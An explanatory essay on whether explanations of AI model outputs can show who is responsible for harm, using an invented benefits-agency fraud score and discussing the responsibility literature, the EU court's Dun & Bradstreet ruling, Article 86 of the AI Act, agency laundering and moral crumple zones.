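# Can explanations of an AI model's output show who is responsible when an organization's use of it causes harm?

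## What a model explanation is, and what it means to be responsible

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a course of treatment or a welfare payment. Some of those decisions are wrong and hurt people. When that happens, a regulator, a judge or the person harmed may ask the organization why the model produced its output, and researchers in explainable AI build methods for answering that question. Such an answer is a model-level explanation, meaning an account of why a model gave a particular output in terms of its inputs, internal workings or written reasoning. Whether it shows who is responsible for the harm depends a good deal on what "responsible" means.

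### A benefits agency and the people around it

Consider an invented benefits agency that scores every claim for suspected fraud with a simple rule:

score = 0.10 + 0.30 (irregular income reports) + 0.15 (recent change of address) + 0.10 (late form)

Every claim's score starts at 0.10, and each feature that is present adds its amount. The agency automatically stops payment on claims that score above 0.50. One claimant has irregular income reports and has recently moved, but she sent her form in on time, so she scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.55. She loses her payments even though she is innocent.

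The agency is the deployer, the organization that uses a model to make or shape decisions. The developer, who built or supplied the model, may be a software company or the agency itself, if its own staff wrote the rule. The other parties are the deployer's employees, such as a caseworker who handles the claimant's file, and the claimant, who is the affected person. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) divides the parties slightly differently, into designers, users and "patients", philosophers' term for those affected by an action. It counts executives and whole corporations among the designers.

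Some law already assigns duties along this chain. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to use them as instructed and to assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI system as a product, and the company that provides it can be liable as its manufacturer.

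### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the writing on responsibility for AI borrows from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished several meanings of "responsibility" in 1968. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI systems. Four senses matter for the claimant: causing a harm, deserving blame for it, owing someone reasons, and being liable in law.

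Causing is the broadest of these. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause of the harm, not the only or most important one. Under a familiar test, a cause is a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. Porter and colleagues prefer a wider test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under either test, the claimant's loss has many causes, including her own move, the 0.15 that the rule attaches to moving, and the agency's threshold. Objects, events and models can be causes, as well as people.

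Blame requires more than helping to cause an outcome. Philosophers since Aristotle have also asked whether the person had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. For Porter and colleagues, a person who deserves blame could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The claimant helped to cause her own score by moving house, but she did nothing blameworthy. A caseworker with no power to prevent an automatic stop would lack control. Porter and colleagues hold that the model cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently.

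Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to those entitled to ask. The claimant can demand to know why the agency stopped her money whether or not anyone there deserves blame. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) gives the example of a banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing someone credit. The banker fails both because he does not know what he is doing and because he has nothing to tell the applicant. On this view, a technical explanation can help people give an answer, but the duty to answer stays with those who build and use the system. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) also lists the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons as a separate dimension of responsibility.

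Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for deserving resentment or punishment, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use it for the duty to explain oneself, which they keep separate from culpability. The term "answerability" avoids this ambiguity. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish the ordinary why-questions people ask one another from the duty of public agencies to explain their actions to a public forum. A benefits agency has this public duty too.

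Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the main route to compensation in cases like these is the tort (civil wrong) of negligence. According to Porter and colleagues, negligence requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Other routes do not require the party that pays to be at fault. Under vicarious liability, one party, usually an employer, is liable for wrongs committed by another acting on its behalf, so an agency could owe compensation for a caseworker's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. No legal system recognizes an AI system as a legal person, so any liability falls on people and institutions.

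Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both blame and liability, but not sufficient for either. Model-level explanations start with causation, by connecting a score to the inputs that produced it. People dispute how much these explanations can show about the other three senses of responsibility.

### Three kinds of model-level explanation

Anyone can work through the agency's rule by hand, so Lima and colleagues would call it transparent, meaning that a person can follow the model's whole procedure. Many models in use are not transparent and may contain millions of interacting variables, so organizations turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. The small rule is still useful here because a reader can check by hand what each kind of explanation consists of.

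**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the output, measured against a chosen baseline. A common baseline sets every input to zero. In the agency's case, this baseline is a claimant with no irregular income, no recent change of address and no late form, who scores 0.10. The actual claimant scores 0.55, and the attribution divides the 0.45 difference into +0.30 for irregular income, +0.15 for the change of address and nothing for the form.

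With such a simple rule the shares are obvious. For more complicated models a leading method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a joint gain or cost among the players of a game. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed it as a common measure for explaining model predictions, under the name SHAP. The procedure is to start from the baseline and switch the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time, in some order, noting how far the score moves at each switch. Then repeat for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all of them. As a formula, for input *i*:

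$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the claimant's values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Three inputs have six possible orders. Irregular income moves the claimant's score by 0.30 in every order because the agency's rule only adds, so averaging changes nothing. Averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the rule instead added 0.45 when a claimant had both irregular income and a recent move, and nothing for either alone. The claimant would still score 0.55. In each order, whichever of the two features came later would be credited with the whole 0.45, so each would average 0.225.

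The Shapley value is appealing because a theorem shows that it is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that an irrelevant input gets nothing. But the theorem does not settle what it means for an input to be "absent". The version above fills in the baseline value. Another version averages the model's output over people in the data who share the features already switched on, and the two can give very different results. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which the finished model ignored. The averaging version still gave those seven a share, while the baseline version gave them zero.

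The baseline is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the population average as a common alternative to zero. If 40 percent of the agency's claimants had irregular reports, 20 percent had moved and 10 percent had sent a late form, the average score would be 0.26. With that average as the baseline, the claimant's irregular income counts for +0.18, her move for +0.12 and her punctual form for −0.01. These numbers and the earlier ones are equally correct, because they compare her with different baselines. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world, which most methods give only under assumptions that users rarely state.

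**A counterfactual explanation** states what change in the inputs would have led to a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that rejects a loan applicant earning £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant earning £45,000. Their definition holds every variable constant except those chosen to change. For the claimant, a counterfactual explanation is that without the address change, she would have scored 0.40 and her payments would have continued.

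Another counterfactual is that she would have scored 0.25 without the irregular income reports. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest change that reverses the outcome as the ideal, but they accept that several counterfactuals are often more helpful than one, partly because some facts are easier to change than others. The claimant, for example, could not easily undo her move. Feature attribution gives the address change half the share it gives irregular income, yet removing either one alone would have saved her payments. Attribution shows how much an input added to the score, not whether the result would have been different without it, and a small contribution can be enough to move a score over the threshold.

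A language model, a system trained to produce text, can supply **written reasons**. Suppose the agency replaced its formula with a language model, and the output included a statement that the claimant's varying income and recent move suggest undeclared work. This is closer to what a human official might write than any list of numbers, and a claimant could read it without help. It is also harder to check. If the agency had attached the same statement to its formula's score, a reader could see at once that the formula contains nothing about undeclared work. A language model has no short formula to compare the statement with. The reasons are more text from the same system, and reading them does not establish that the facts they mention produced the decision.

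### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people can fairly be blamed for a machine's behavior only if they can control and predict it, and that the makers and operators of machines that learn in use can do too little of either. If this is right, no explanation of such a machine's output, however good, could show who is responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias imagined an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour after changing its own settings to suit the building's traffic. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the same problem arises with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because neither the developer nor the user who prompted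 the agent can predict what it will do.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel has no control over the car, but she knew the risk when she set out. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that people who knowingly put an unpredictable system to work are responsible in the same way for the kinds of accident they could foresee. The argument allows for a responsibility gap where the consequences were unforeseeable. Matthias grants in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, though he calls that a different point. It may be the main point for organizations, since they decide whether to deploy a system and, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes, how much authority to give it, what evidence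 to keep and which risks to accept.

The benefits agency's case differs from those Matthias had in mind because its rule does not learn. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight combinations, so anyone could have written out every possible score before the first claim arrived. If nobody seems responsible for what happened to the claimant, the machine's unpredictability is not the reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that bureaucracies and corporations can produce gaps in blame without any learning machine, because so many people each do a small part.

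Some would say that an explanation of the 0.55 can help considerably in showing who is responsible for the claimant's lost payments. Once she knows that the address change tipped her score, she can dispute something specific, and an investigator can trace the output back to the people who built and used the model. Others think the explanation misdirects blame, because it presents the model as the decision-maker and the claimant as someone who could have avoided the result. Still others would focus less on the score and more on the agency, examining who decided to use the model, for what purpose, and with what provision for mistakes.

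## The case that explanations let people challenge decisions and trace responsibility

Courts and officials often make people give reasons for decisions that hurt others. If a caseworker had stopped the claimant's payments by hand, she could have asked him why. Supporters of model explanations think the agency should still have to answer that question when a formula makes the decision, and they expect the answer to help settle who is at fault. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that when a system causes harm, somebody must be able to trace its reasoning before responsibility can be assigned, much as people ask why someone acted before deciding how much to blame them.

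### Asking of models what the law asks of people

A group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard made an early version of the argument in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). They started from the fact that explaining decisions takes time and effort. A doctor who justified every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. So society requires people to explain their decisions only under certain conditions, and the group identified three: the decision affected someone else, knowing whether it was mistaken would be useful (usually because the injured person could then get a remedy), and there is some reason to suspect a mistake.

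The suspicion of error can come from the inputs, as when a lender refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report, or from the outcome, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. It can also come from the decision-maker's incentives. Company directors, for example, may have to explain their decisions because they could profit at their shareholders' expense. When an injury is serious and has an obvious remedy, less evidence of error is needed to justify a demand for reasons. The benefits claimant has a good case for demanding them, since she lost her income, the agency could restore it, and she knows she is innocent.

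US law roughly follows this pattern. A plaintiff must show an injury that a court could redress and produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. The details vary a lot, however. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. In employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for an injury it caused even if it did nothing wrong, so its reasons are irrelevant. Even on this view, then, explanations matter to liability mainly where liability depends on fault.

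Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that legally required explanations usually have to show what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. People answer such questions about a human official without tracing signals through the official's neurons, and the group thinks investigators can answer them about a model without examining its inner workings. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can run the model again with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the decision changes.

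The same approach can be used to check an explanation. An explanation is faithful in a given case if the output it predicts matches the model's actual output, both for the original input and for small changes to it. Suppose the benefits agency told the claimant that her irregular income was enough by itself to stop her payments. This implies that she would have lost them even if she had not moved. But her score without the move is only 0.40, so the explanation is wrong, and an investigator could discover this without seeing the formula. Anyone with access to the model can count how often an explanation system passes this test, so a regulator could require it to pass in a given proportion of cases, or in certain kinds of case.

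Explaining a model's decision takes more preparation than explaining a person's. A doctor can usually answer a question about a diagnosis long afterwards, even if she never expected it. An organization can rerun a model's decision only if it stored the inputs, and explaining the decision in terms such as "age" or "gender" may require training the system beforehand to recognize them. If nobody recorded the ages of the people in the data, nobody can find out which other inputs are standing in for age. This is a particular problem in lawsuits, where the relevant terms often emerge only after the harm. Courts can deal with missing records, for example by drawing inferences against the party that should have kept them.

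Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that, for now, the law should require explanations from AI systems wherever it would require them from a human. This would stop decision-makers from "hiding" behind a model without requiring explanations for trivial decisions, such as when a toaster should stop. They thought the burden would be manageable but admitted that they had little data on it. They also warned that small companies would find the engineering harder to afford, and that some might choose a worse model because it was easier to explain.

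They compared explanations with statistics on a system's overall performance. Such statistics can reveal discrimination that no single case would show, but they cannot assign blame for a particular decision. If the agency proved that its rule wrongly stopped payments to only one claimant in a thousand, an innocent claimant would still not know what had happened in her own case.

### Explanations for the person judged

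Wachter and colleagues were more interested in what the affected person could do with an explanation. They wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time.

The most concrete argument for explanations is that they help people contest decisions. An organization may hold tens of thousands of items of data about someone. EU law lets people correct errors in their data, but as Wachter and colleagues read it, organizations need not tell them which items affected a decision. Someone looking for a mistake might therefore have to check everything. A counterfactual explanation narrows the search. If an applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a higher income, she can check the income on file and challenge it if it is wrong. If it is right, she may still want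 to know whether to reapply after a pay rise.

None of this requires anyone to examine the model's internal workings. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, so the organization doesn't have to teach a layperson how a neural network works. It also reveals little about the model's design, which matters to companies that want to protect trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues accept that people may have good reasons to want to know why the model treats income as relevant, which a counterfactual does not explain, but they deny that anyone needs to know this to contest a decision. That seems right for the benefits claimant, who doesn't need to know how the agency arrived at 0.15 to argue that moving house is not a sign of fraud.

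A counterfactual is less dependable as advice about the future. By the time an applicant has raised her income, the lender may have replaced the model. She may also have changed another input, for example by switching jobs to earn more. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Without such a promise, an applicant can use a counterfactual to contest the old decision but can't rely on it to plan.

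### Keeping a person in control

Another argument is that if employees who use a model know why it reached its result, they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule that result, which leaves them in control and therefore morally responsible for what follows. Robbins (2019) describes this argument in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* but rejects it. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, supports this view, arguing that an explanation lets people justify what they do, that being able to justify it makes them responsible, and that their responsibility keeps the decision under meaningful human control.

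Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe an invented hiring case. A company's fully automated system ranks a Black woman named April last, perhaps because of her race and gender, and she never gets an interview. Nobody at the company rejected her. The people who bought or built the system might be indirectly responsible, but so many contributed that it may be impossible to say who was at fault. They may also have had no way to foresee this result, or have chosen the least biased system anyone could make.

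As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose that the system only recommend and that a human resources manager, Herbert, make the decision. Herbert could then be directly responsible. But blame also requires knowledge. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbor does not deserve blame. Herbert is in a similar position if he sees only that April came last. He needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons he can weigh against his own. *That wasn't me!*, a shorter account by Baum's co-author Eva Schmidt, concludes that recruiters who see the explanation and follow the recommendation anyway understand the moral significance of what they are doing, so others can hold them accountable for it.

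One reason to try so hard to have someone to blame is that Herbert will take more care if he expects to answer for the result. Baum and colleagues also think that April is owed something that the victim of a natural disaster is not, because people set up and used the system that harmed her. It seems unjust if she cannot fairly be angry with any of them.

Robbins has two objections. One is that this argument calls for an explanation addressed to the user, which may be of no use to the person judged. A doctor may be able to evaluate a heat map of the areas in a brain scan that led to a diagnosis, but the patient cannot. A loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income still doesn't know whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. One explanation may therefore not serve both Herbert and April, though this doesn't refute the argument.

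His other objection, the "catch" of his title, is that people can't judge an explanation unless they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This doesn't seem to follow, because a judge can know that race must play no part in a prediction of reoffending without knowing how to write a program that makes good predictions. Ruling some considerations out takes much less knowledge than weighing all the others. The objection is stronger when a model relies on an obscure pattern in the data that nobody knows whether to accept.

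Supporters of the control argument acknowledge that it has limits. Baum and colleagues address moral blame and leave legal liability open. They also accept full automation in some cases where there is no time for a handover, such as driving, or where little is at stake. The argument also depends on the person who receives the explanation having the power to act on it. A caseworker at the benefits agency lacks that power because payments stop automatically.

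### A phone contract worth €10 a month

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In a case about a very small contract, the EU's highest court has since held that the GDPR does contain such a right.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data received "equal weighting" in it. It challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

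In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's information. She had good reason to check it because, according to the Vienna court, it showed that she had very good credit standing, while she had been refused after being profiled as unable to afford €10 a month.

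The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" for people subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Its reasoning is close to the argument for contestability. The GDPR entitles people to express their view of such a decision and to contest it, and the Court held that they cannot fully do either without first understanding the reasons for it. The Court also noted that access to one's data serves other rights, including the right to compensation.

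An organization must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. Providing an algorithm or other complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand them. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. If the result that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed did differ from the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

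The Court also held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The Court found this law incompatible with the GDPR, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance.

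When the Court of Justice ruled, more than five years after CK first won, the judges in Vienna still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further, covering decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including those where an employee makes the final decision. It applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

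Dun & Bradstreet, which produced CK's score, had to explain it in her case. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, which would be the phone operator that used the score to turn her away. Her kind of case could well qualify, since Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and also "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The role matters because organizations can use the same output in different ways. Two benefits agencies might both give the claimant a score of 0.55. One stops her payments automatically, while the other sends her file to a caseworker, who reads it and then stops the payments. An explanation of the score would be identical at both agencies. An explanation of the system's role would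 show that the caseworker at the second agency reviewed the file and could have prevented the harm, which is a large part of what an investigator would want to know.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but whether anyone can use it yet is complicated. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from the same day. For Annex III systems the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is not in those sections, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the remaining provisions begin to apply on 2 August 2026 unless they are already in force or have been postponed.

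But Article 86 gives people rights only where a system is high-risk, and Article 6, which defines "high-risk", is among the postponed provisions. Slides that the European Commission presented in December 2025, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explain that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 may apply but has no practical effect. The slides described the Commission's proposal. The final law changed some details but also postpones the section containing Article 6, so the same reasoning holds. In effect, people cannot rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027.

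### What would have to be true

Explanations can do what their supporters hope only if they are complete enough to trace the choices that mattered. An explanation of the claimant's score of 0.55 identifies her change of address and the 0.15 that the rule attaches to it. Unless somebody adds more, it leaves out the threshold of 0.50, who chose it, and whether they knew how many innocent people would score above it. Article 86 would add some of this by requiring an account of the system's role, but describing that role does not explain why people gave it to the system.

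Explanations must also be reliable. CK received information that apparently contradicted the assessment that cost her the contract, and she could not tell from that information that anything was wrong. The test Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose would help, but only if someone other than the company can run the model. Otherwise the affected person has to rely on an explanation that comes from the organization she is accusing and is produced by a method that may be unreliable.

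Finally, people must be able to use the explanations they receive. For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, so there is some experience of how people use those reasons. An explanation helps the benefits claimant only if she receives it while she can still appeal, she understands it, and someone who can restore her payments has to consider her appeal. Appealing must also cost her less than she could recover, which is unlikely to have been true for a phone contract worth €10 a month.

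## The case that explanations move blame onto the model and the people it judges

An explanation may end the search for who is responsible before it reaches the people behind the output, even though those who want explanations for this purpose expect them to lead there. For example, an official who learns that the benefits claimant lost her payments partly because she had moved may take that as a complete answer and never ask who set the threshold.

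This worry dates back to at least 1996, when Helen Nissenbaum, who writes on ethics and technology, described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. So many people contribute to a system that nobody can say whose fault a failure was. Developers excuse software errors as inevitable. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. And people blame the computer, because it now does jobs that responsible humans used to do. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. She thought that once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played in it.

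Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that machine learning has made it more respectable to blame the computer. Suppose engineers show that a system detects tumors with 94 percent accuracy, and it does just as well in practice. When it misses someone's tumor, they can say it performed as expected, as though the error rate were a fact of nature, even though somebody decided that 94 percent was good enough. Cooper and colleagues consider readable models useful but insufficient for finding who is accountable, because people also need to know who did what in building and using the system.

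Lima and colleagues go further and argue that explanations can make matters worse. They say that a model that gives reasons looks like something people can blame, and that a person who learns what would have changed the result looks as if she controlled it. In their view, the companies that design the explanations can exploit both impressions. Experiments can test whether people form these impressions, but finding out whether companies exploit them requires records of what the companies do, and the argument could be right about one and wrong about the other.

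### A model that gives reasons

Lima and colleagues use the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which blaming someone is a response to the reasons they acted on. If a friend misses your wedding because she preferred to watch football, you blame her and think differently about the friendship, but you don't if she was in hospital. On this account, people will blame a thing only if it appears to act for reasons. A system that gives only a score of 0.55 doesn't appear to act for reasons, but adding "because her varying income and recent move suggest undeclared work" makes it appear to, at least to a reader who doesn't know how it produced the sentence. If the reasons are bad, the reader may hold them against the system.

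Psychologists have found that people blame an agent more when they think it acted intentionally, and that they also blame agents they consider capable of preventing the harm. Lima and colleagues expect explanations to make algorithms seem more intentional and more capable of preventing harm, partly because studies show that users trust explanations too much. Earlier experiments found that people blame algorithms for harm, and in bail decisions blame them about as much as human judges. Lima and colleagues' claim that explanations add to this blame is an inference from the psychology.

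A court can hold a developer liable no matter whom the public blames. But Lima and colleagues argue that a law that strays too far from ordinary ideas of responsibility may be unfamiliar to the people it governs and may discourage them from adopting useful systems. Public opinion also affects which laws are passed, as it did with genetically modified organisms.

Not all of the psychology supports this case. Lima and colleagues note that good reasons reduce blame. The form of the explanation probably matters too. "+0.15 for a change of address" reads like a line from a rulebook, so a reader might well wonder who wrote it, whereas fluent prose is more likely to suggest that a mind made the decision. More importantly, people can blame the model without blaming the agency any less. An explanation obscures human responsibility only if it lowers the blame that people place on the agency, and an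 experiment that measures only blame for the model can't show whether that happens.

### A claimant who learns what she could have changed

Some philosophers hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if, among other things, somebody understands what it can do and how it affects the world. That person is a candidate for responsibility. Supporters of explanations hope it will be someone who builds or uses the system. But Lima and colleagues point out that organizations often design post-hoc explanations for the person affected by the system, and Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals to help that person. If the explanation gives her the understanding these philosophers require, she may seem to be the one in control.

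The benefits claimant learns that moving ended her payments only after she has moved and the payments have stopped, so the explanation comes too late for her to prevent the loss. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her for lack of collateral can't use the information if she has no collateral to offer. Some explanations don't even help people understand the output. A heat map can show which part of an image mattered to a model without showing how the model used it. Lima and colleagues also cite studies in which people with a background in AI misused explanations.

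They apply the point to US employment law, which requires the person who alleges intentional discrimination to prove it. An employer that explains its model's decisions to rejected applicants may appear to have given them what they need to do so. If the applicants then fail to prove discrimination, the failure looks like their own, although they neither control nor understand the system.

One can reply that a counterfactual does not establish fault. A reader can accept that the claimant's move was one cause of her loss without thinking she should have stayed where she was. Few people regard moving house as a good reason to stop someone's benefits, so the explanation might even turn them against the agency. But "You would have kept your payments if your form had arrived on time" suggests carelessness. Whether people blame the affected person may therefore depend a lot on which fact the explanation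 mentions.

### Who chooses the explanation

The agency has some choice about which cause to mention. Either reporting her income regularly or staying at her old address would have kept the claimant's payments going, so the agency can truthfully cite either one. Mentioning only the income reports hints that she did something wrong, while mentioning only the move makes the agency's own rule look arbitrary.

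Lima and colleagues worry that designers will choose whichever explanations suit them. They compare the danger to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick users into acting against their own interests. A company could also present the model as the real decision-maker, or voluntarily offer explanations as evidence of good conduct to persuade legislators not to regulate. Designers often have the most money to compensate victims, so they have a reason to shift the blame. Lima and colleagues accept that other parties may be responsible too.

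Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call hiding behind a process in this way "agency laundering". They give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies, an invented field. She has the authority to do it herself but doesn't want to anger the people who teach it. So she appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and when people complain, she says the committee decided.

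By their definition, someone launders her agency when all of the following hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She gives another person or process a part in causing what happens.
3. She credits that process, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how far she caused the outcome herself.
5. As a result, she fails to give an adequate account of something for which she is responsible.

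The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A chair who appoints the same committee because she believes in democratic departments owes her colleagues an explanation of that choice and can give it honestly. Software sellers often make claims of neutrality. The American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) points out that they sometimes promote automated decisions as free of human bias when the systems have learned from biased human decisions.

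An explanation can itself shift blame away from the organization. The ride-hailing company Uber charges more when demand is high, and its app tells drivers when to expect these "surge" prices. If enough drivers respond, the extra supply can make the surge disappear. Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Supply and demand did affect the price, but Uber had designed the pricing system and used its predictions to get drivers onto the road. Rubel and colleagues argue that Uber owed disappointed drivers an account of its role.

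An organization can shift blame just as well by withholding an explanation. Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to score teachers by their students' test results, and over three years it removed between 20 and 25 percent of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores. The district refused to correct individual scores because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' results. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because the district defended the system as a reliable measure of student progress, which is different from a teacher's contribution to that progress.

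Houston is the best answer to the fear that organizations will use explanations to avoid blame. They can already use secrecy for that, and Cooper and colleagues list trade secrets among the grounds on which suppliers refuse independent audits. If explanations reliably moved blame elsewhere, companies would probably be eager to give them, but Dun & Bradstreet spent years resisting CK's request for one. Still, a company may resist giving a full explanation but willingly give a vague one, such as the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet mentioned to her.

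Rubel and colleagues also describe a case that they think involved no laundering. A Wisconsin judge sentencing Eric Loomis referred to a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary system. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had also given independent reasons, and it prohibited courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge still had to answer for the sentence, even though the system stayed proprietary. By this standard, an organization uses a model explanation as cover when it gives the explanation in place of its own reasons.

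The same test applies to claims that nobody is responsible. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether Matthias's responsibility gaps exist, but they imagine a company whose self-learning toy knocks over a child. If the company sold the toy without testing for this and then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury, it is laundering its agency. We would need evidence of real companies' conduct, not just a definition, to know whether and how often they do this.

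### The nearest employee

Blame can also move to the person operating the system, rather than to the model or the affected person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control over what the technology did takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable reading the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane until it stalled, meaning its wings began to lose lift. The plane was soon at so steep an angle that its computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Pilots recover from such a stall by lowering the nose,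 but whenever a pilot did this, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the system gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had known that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This one had met that standard, so the crew was the only part of the system left to call faulty.

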